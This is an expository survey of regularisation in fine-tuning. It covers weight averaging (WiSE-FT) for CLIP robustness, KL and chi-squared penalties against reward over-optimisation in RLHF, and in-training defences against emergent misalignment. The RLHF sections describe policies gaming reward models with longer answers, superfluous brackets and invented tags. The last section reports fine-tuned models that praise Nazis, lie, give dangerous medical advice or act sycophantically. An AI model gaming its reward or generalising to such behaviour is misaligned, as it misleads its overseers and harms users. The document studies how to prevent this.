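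A random output layer cannot fully explain the loss of robustness either. Wortsman and colleagues built CLIP's output layer from the features of the captions, so it worked well before fine-tuning began, yet full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted collections by almost 5 points.

Their remedy, *WiSE-FT*, leaves the fine-tuning itself unchanged. It takes the pretrained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ1 and averages them, weight by weight:

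θ = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1

The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run. Trying a different α requires no further training.

| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

At α = 0.5 the averaged network beat both of the networks it came from, on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. The exact value of α mattered little. Choosing it by ImageNet accuracy alone would have given a value between 0.6 and 0.7, where the average accuracy over the shifts was still about 75% to 76%.

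The same mixture scored between 1.7 and 23.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning under six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. On the original distribution, it scored at most 0.3 points lower. With BASIC-L, another model pretrained on images and text, the gain on the five ImageNet shifts was over 7 points.

Averaging is closely related to the L2-SP penalty. If the curvature c were the same for every weight, the penalty would produce exactly the averaged network with α = c/(c + λ). In real networks the curvature varies, so the penalty lets a weight move almost all the way to its fine-tuned value if changing it greatly improves the fit to the new data, while averaging reverses the same share of every change.

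With a medium-sized CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues found that no penalty strength, learning rate or length of training beat the best averaged networks. These settings are also hard to choose from ordinary test data. Two learning rates that gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet gave accuracies as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues averaged a pretrained network with a version fine-tuned from it, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They report this as an observation and leave the explanation open.

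Averaging the weights is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the pretrained model scores "lemon" 3 points above "tennis ball" while the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". The average puts "lemon" ahead by 1 point. The average therefore tends to follow the more confident model, meaning the one with the larger gap between its top two scores. This was the pretrained model on most of the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, and on each kind of image it was usually the more accurate one. The deep ensembles that Shah and colleagues tested failed because their members all made the same mistakes. The pretrained and fine-tuned models had been trained on different data, and their mistakes differed more.

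### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Plain fine-tuning still causes the same trouble. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it severely reduces accuracy both under distribution shift and on zero-shot tasks. Whether the older remedies still work is harder to judge, because many recent comparisons continue to use CLIP models from 2021. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned one of the smaller ones on ImageNet:

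| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 57.4% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 57.6% | 8.9% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

WiSE-FT was again the best method under shift, but it scored only 1.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning there and 4.7 points lower on ImageNet. The gain was small partly because ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage. The loss on ImageNet is more surprising, because Wortsman and colleagues found that, for a medium-sized CLIP model, α = 0.5 came within 0.9 points of the best ImageNet accuracy of any mixture.

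TPGM, which learns a separate limit on how far each layer may move from its pretrained weights, kept most of both benefits. None of these anchors helped against adversarial images, which the pretrained model already handled very poorly. GRACE, which *The Geometry of Robustness* proposes, did help against them, and it also controls the curvature of the loss and the alignment of the features.

*Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a newer model, SigLIP, on finding pictures of the same product. L2-SP slightly lowered performance on this task and did not significantly protect performance on general images. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 raised the product retrieval score by 19.5 points over the pretrained model, less than full fine-tuning could, while the score for general images fell by only 0.1. Like the earlier results, these favour averaging over the penalty,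 but they measure forgetting of other tasks, which is not quite the same as robustness on the new one.

An anchor can also constrain something other than the weights, and developers of language models usually anchor the outputs. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* proposes preserving the relative distances between the features of different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes CAR-FT, which penalises changes in how the image encoder matches images to a fixed set of descriptions of their context. The paper's own method changes only the image encoder and performs as well as the best existing methods, though the tests again used a CLIP model from 2021.

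There is less evidence for models that answer questions about images. *LARGO* (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-weight model of this kind, and reports better robustness than other fine-tuning methods while keeping accuracy on familiar questions. This claim comes from the method's developers, and it does not show how L2-SP or WiSE-FT would perform on such a model.

### When the pretrained model is wrong

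The anchor helped because CLIP's pretraining data included many kinds of pictures, so the sketches and artworks in these tests were unusual only compared with the fine-tuning data. In the one-weight example, the weight with zero curvature stays at its pretrained value whether or not that value is right.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating the animal task with an older pretrained network, whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both ordinary and shifted images, scoring 71% against 66% on the shifted ones. Keeping these weaker features unchanged did more harm than distorting them. On satellite images, the two-stage method scored 51.8% in-distribution, against 56.5% for full fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were poor there too.

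Two sources disagree about whether averaging helps when the pretrained model is weak. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 to several fine-tuning methods. Averaging improved all of them on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures on which zero-shot CLIP is already strong. On iWildCam, a wildlife dataset on which zero-shot CLIP does poorly, it made all of them worse. But Wortsman and colleagues reported a gain of 6.2 points on iWildCam, although their zero-shot model scored below 30%. The two studies used different fine-tuning methods and possibly different models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Averaging is evidently less reliable when the pretrained model is weak, but it can still help.

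A pretrained model may also have learned a misleading feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. An anchor preserves that feature along with the useful ones, because it penalises only distance from the pretrained model. If a few fine-tuning images contradict the feature, the anchor limits how much they can correct it. A few images add little curvature to the loss, and with a curvature of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, a weight moves only 9% of the way to its corrected value.

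## Limiting how far a language model drifts from where its reward model is reliable

An anchor can also guard against the errors of a second model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce outputs that another network, the *reward model*, scores highly. The reward model learned to score outputs from examples, which do little to determine its scores on unusual outputs. The usual safeguard keeps the language model close to the kind of output on which the reward model was trained, and leaves the reward model itself unchanged.

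### How training leads to outputs the reward model has never seen

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, R. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses from an initial language model and ask people which response in each pair is better. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, this loss assumes that σ of the difference in true reward is the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 2, for example, means a preference 88% of the time. The loss depends only on the responses in the pairs, so it puts no direct constraint on the score of text that the initial model almost never writes.

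Reinforcement learning then makes the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, more likely to produce high-scoring responses. This training amounts to a search for inputs that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are high by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps, as Gao and colleagues had seen policies do.

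"Longer is better" is a weird inference, and the unusual inputs that expose it come from training, not from an attacker or a change in the world. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual remedy is an anchoring penalty on the policy's outputs. For a given prompt, training maximises

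E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where π is the policy, π0 is the reference model (usually the policy before reinforcement learning), r(x) is the reward for output x, the average E is over outputs from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

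r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β·log Z

Substituting this for r(x) in the objective cancels the terms in π0 and leaves

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior over outputs, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. The reward counts as evidence about which outputs people want, and β sets the strength of that evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update of the prior. Errors in the reward are also treated as evidence.

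Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The penalty therefore also preserves variety. They concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing β.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the choice matters. A reference model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the third output and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for π* gives these results:

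| β | First output | Second output | Third output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the true quality rises at first and then drops below its starting level. The reference model makes the first output 24.5 times as likely as the third, but the third output's reward is 0.1 higher, which multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.1/β). This multiplier exceeds 24.5 once β is below about 0.03. The penalty works here as long as the bad output is rare enough under the reference model, for the given β, to offset the error in its reward.

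### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold-standard reward

Tracking true quality during training would require people to assess a very large number of outputs. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

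They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to its starting level closely followed

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n

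d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gains have disappeared at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, they have disappeared at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

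Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline began later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. Making the policy larger barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

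Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model.

Random noise in the reward cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, optimisation raises the gold score on average by half as much as the proxy score, and never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy failing on outputs outside its training distribution.

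Most of their runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL divergence but left its gold score unchanged. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, which only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which may already have had some of the penalty's effect.

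Another option is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them, which extends its training data to the kind of outputs it now has to score. If the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds, k rounds raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Why a KL limit fails when errors are heavy-tailed

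The KL divergence charges surprisingly little for making a very rare output somewhat less rare. Suppose the reference model produces a particular output once in a million times, and the policy raises this to 1% while scaling down all other outputs equally. The divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

If the reward for that output is too high by 10,000, the average reward rises by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The policy has not improved, because the other 99% of its outputs are the same kind as before. Even a limit of 0.1 nats, far below the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 sampling, would allow this.

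*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about *heavy-tailed* rewards, those whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target M and any positive limit ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, that policy may be no better than the reference model.

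The proof raises the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t. Each of those outputs has a reward of more than t, so together they add about c to the average. The cost is roughly

(c/t)·log(1/P(reward > t))

and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero. For example, take c = 100 and let the probability of exceeding t be t⁻³. The cost is 0.22 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.003 nats at t = 1,000,000.

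Light-tailed rewards behave very differently. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same construction requires a divergence of about 100 nats however large t is. If the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most s·√(2K), so 0.082 nats can add only about 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of the true utility, both are light-tailed and the true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches 0.

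The negative result establishes that bad policies exist within the KL limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds them depends on the details of the training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using outputs sampled from it, and an output with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the problem, but it can introduce errors, for example in a stock-trading system where rare, enormous gains and losses matter.

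### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly Gaussian. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also Gaussian.

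Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's normal output. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). Raising that probability to 1% would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward, which is far less reward per nat than in the example above.

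This suggests that heavy tails were not a practical problem for these two models. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the models are small by current standards.

Light tails don't guarantee good results either, because the positive theorem also requires errors to be independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true utility is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high rewards come almost entirely from large errors on outputs of middling quality, so selecting for higher rewards eventually stops improving the true utility.

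They think this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since independent, light-tailed errors would not have produced it. Alternatively, they suggest, the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors. In either case, a KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

Other measures of divergence penalise rare outputs more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward within a fixed limit for sub-Weibull tails, a class that includes some heavy tails but not ones as heavy as t⁻³.

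Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1

For the output that went from one in a million to 1%, it is about 0.01²/0.000001 = 100, while the KL divergence was 0.082.

Their argument starts from the idea that a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Let ρ be that correlation, and let s_true and s_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. They prove that

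(gain in true reward)/s_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[ (gain in proxy reward)/s_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ]

for any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², where λ = s_proxy·√(1 − ρ²). This λ is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict.

In the example, the error is 10,000 one time in a million and otherwise zero, so its standard deviation is 10. If the error is independent of the true reward, λ is also 10, and the penalty is 10 × √100 = 100, which cancels the false gain of 100. In practice nobody knows ρ exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values for λ.

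### Penalising the states a policy reaches

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

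They therefore penalised divergence in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states a policy reaches and actions it takes over time. A separate network estimates this divergence by learning to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Penalty | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
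|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the reference. Penalties on actions prevented this, but results barely improved in pandemic response and got slightly worse in glucose control. Penalties on states and actions improved on the reference in every case. Choosing χ² over KL mattered less, and for the chatbot the difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which developers could not identify without access to the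 true reward.

In this framework, a chatbot that gives a single reply takes only one action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises changes in the distribution of the reward model's internal features, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

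### KL penalties in recent practice

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with an exact check, such as maths problems with known answers. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also sets β to 0, following other recent work. An exact check stays accurate as the outputs change, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point.

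Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a second language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Regularisation | Reward from exact check | Reward from language model |
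|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty made almost no difference. With the language model as judge, training without a penalty destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems, because the policy learned to produce superfluous brackets and invented tags that earned high scores. In a smaller model, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% with the exact check and raised it from 20.7% to 24.2% with the judge.

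Even when the reward comes from an exact check, a KL penalty can help if training is unstable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger β generally lowered accuracy on maths problems, but a small β prevented instability when the policy learned from outputs from its older versions, a common way to speed up large training runs.

They also found that some common implementations don't apply the intended penalty. Developers can't sum over every possible output, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. The simplest estimate is log(π(x)/π0(x)) for each sampled output, which is correct on average. However, if a developer adds this estimate to the training loss, its gradient averages to zero for any β. The penalty then contributes only noise, and some of these runs became unstable. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct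 gradient.

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds a different estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. Training is stable, but the gradient is biased. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.05, the version with an unbiased gradient achieved relative gains of 6% on maths problems and 19% on science questions, which were not part of the training.

*Gradient regularisation*, which did best in the table, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors, because true quality should not change sharply between similar responses. In RLHF experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy's responses beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without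 regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. All of these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty gave a benefit beyond that of stopping early, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the best policy after i rounds of this is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/i. But on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, resets did better than any fixed β, so the formula for the best policy does not determine which policy training reaches. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the long training between resets also leads to flatter regions. Neither method helps if the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region, and they warn that gradient regularisation could steer training towards one.

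## Language models that generalise too broadly from narrow fine-tuning

Developers also fine-tune language models without a reward model, by training them to imitate example answers. The examples often come from a single field, such as medicine or programming, so they do little to determine how the model answers questions about anything else.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

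If every fine-tuning example answers a medical question with bad advice, the examples fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "give bad advice". Nothing in the data contradicts the model's old behaviour on other subjects, but the gradient steps that change its medical answers also change its other answers, because a language model uses many of the same weights for every subject. In the two-input example, by contrast, a weight that had no effect on the training data kept its old value.

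### Five interventions during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tested what a company that sells fine-tuning could do about this. The company does not know what its customers' data will contain, so an intervention has to prevent broad harm without stopping the model from learning the customer's task.

They used four training sets, which covered insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each set had 6,000 examples with subtly harmful answers, and they trained on 5,400 of these. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 32 billion weights, using *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA with rank 32 trains 256,000 numbers instead of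 16 million.

The first intervention is a KL penalty, the same kind of anchor that developers use against errors in a reward model. Training minimises

(cross-entropy on the example answers) + λ·KL(trained model, original model)

where the divergence compares the two models' next-word probabilities on the training examples. LoRA makes this cheap, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original model. The main experiments used λ = 0.1.

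The other four work as follows:

- A *feature-distance penalty*, called LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal features at every fifth layer.
- *Persona vectors* are directions in feature space. Kaczér and colleagues subtracted the model's average features under a "helpful" prompt from those under an "evil" prompt, and added the difference to the features during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction themselves, and the developer removes the added vector afterwards.
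- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, and the developer removes it before use.
- *Interleaving* mixes harmless examples from a general collection into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%, or about 270 examples.

They also tried choosing the harmless examples instead of sampling them at random. Let L be a model's average loss per token on an example answer. Each candidate gets the score

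(L of misaligned models − L of the original model) / (L of the original model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. If the original model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The method thus picks answers that come naturally to the original model and not to misaligned ones. The misaligned models had trained on the other harmful datasets, so the selection did not depend on seeing the customer's data in advance. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent on general questions, so the final version leaves refusals out.

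To measure emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. They applied the same test to 30 questions from the training domain that were not used in training. A high rate of misaligned answers to these questions means the model learned what the data taught, which serves as a proxy for learning a customer's task.

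### Results for bad medical advice

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-weight model after training on bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned.

| Intervention | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, medical | Incoherent, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% | 32.07% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% | 3.54% |
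| Feature-distance penalty | 20.21% | 11.08% | 51.27% | 32.07% |
| Persona vector | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% | 2.83% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% | 17.03% |
| Random safe examples | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% | 31.03% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% | 31.74% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but the model also learned less from the medical data. The penalty reduced this learning more on the other three datasets, where in-domain misalignment fell by about half for code and by about 60% for legal and security advice.

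At λ = 0.03, general misalignment fell by about half, to 10.25%, while in-domain misalignment stayed at 52.53%. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment disappeared, but in-domain misalignment was only 6.60%, so the model had learned very little.

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of five strengths between 0.01 and 1. It did not reduce in-domain learning either, so it may have been too weak. This makes the experiment poor evidence against anchoring features in general.

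Selected safe examples reduced general misalignment as much as the KL penalty did, with no loss of in-domain learning. One likely reason is that the safe examples show the model how to answer questions outside medicine. The KL penalty has no direct effect on those answers, because it compares the two models only on the training examples, which are all about medicine. The safe examples regularise the model by supplying evidence about cases that the harmful examples don't cover, much as extra points just outside the training range helped to tell a sine wave from a polynomial.

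Selecting examples had a less clear advantage in the larger model. After medical training, 5% of selected examples reduced general misalignment from 35.42% to 7.89%, compared with 11.33% for random examples and 2.50% for the KL penalty. After training on legal and security advice, selected examples did slightly worse than random ones. With 20% of selected examples, general misalignment after medical training was 1.17%. In-domain misalignment was 58.80%, compared with 64.33% without any intervention.

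Almost all of these scores come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. The main effect of the KL penalty is much larger, and it appeared for all four datasets and both model sizes.

### When the task contradicts the original model

A penalty on any departure from the original model could also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the operators have new meanings. For example, if + and × swap meanings, then

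(4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2

equals 8, because 4 + 2 now means 4 times 2, which is 8, and the × then adds 2 to it before the final subtraction.

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three operator redefinitions tested. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as without any training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalty did not reduce accuracy (48% with it, 37% without). None of the other interventions prevented the model from learning the new meanings.

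The complete failure is more than the formula for the loss would suggest. If the divergence runs from the original model to the trained one, the best next-word distribution for a given position is

(target + λ·original) / (1 + λ)

where "target" puts all its probability on the word in the training example. This is a weighted average of data and prior, like the solution for a single weight under an L2-SP penalty. With λ = 0.1, the correct word would still get at least 91% of the probability. If the divergence runs the other way, a word to which the original model gave a chance of one in a million would still reach about two thirds. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for instance because of how the code adds it up over tokens, or training may have been too short to overcome it.

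The penalty did not lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of the questions exactly right. After fine-tuning, it answered 41.6% exactly right without the penalty and 44.6% with it. Kaczér and colleagues repeated this experiment five times for ordinary fine-tuning, persona vectors and inoculation prompts, but not for the KL penalty. The five ordinary runs differed by only about a point, so the penalty at least seems to have done no harm. They conclude that we don't yet know how much a KL penalty would hinder real customers.

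They also tried reinforcement learning on school maths problems, this time with three runs per setting. Training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1.0, accuracy fell to 61%. Mixing in safe examples did not hurt accuracy, but the persona vector, which had been very effective against emergent misalignment, reduced it to 38% at the strength used in the main experiments.

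### A line that links narrow and broad misbehaviour

An intervention can reduce emergent misalignment simply by making the model learn less. To recognise when this has happened, researchers need to know how much general misbehaviour normally accompanies a given amount of in-domain learning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this relationship in five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model many times with different settings. Some runs used examples of unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others used examples of *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user). A language model then judged how often each trained model behaved this way inside and outside its training domain.

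The rates closely followed a straight line after a transformation called the *probit*. The probit is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal probability function Φ, so it turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into 1, 16% into −1 and 2.3% into −2. A *probit-linear* relationship has the form

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the domain) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate inside the domain)

where α is the intercept and β the slope. The transformation spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in behaviour. Earlier research had found the same kind of line for the accuracy of image classifiers on familiar and shifted test sets.

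For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variation across all models and settings. Its predictions were less precise when Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and used the line fitted to the others to predict how often that model gave unsafe answers. The median R², the share of variation explained, was then 0.67, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

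When misbehaviour outside the fine-tuning domain rises with learning inside it, a lower learning rate or fewer training examples reduces the misbehaviour mainly because the model has learned less. A method improves the trade-off only if it reduces misbehaviour outside the domain for the same amount of learning inside it.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two common regularisers, LoRA and weight decay, and neither changed it much. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 across full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256. They also differed by at most 0.13 across weight decay strengths from 0 to 0.1.

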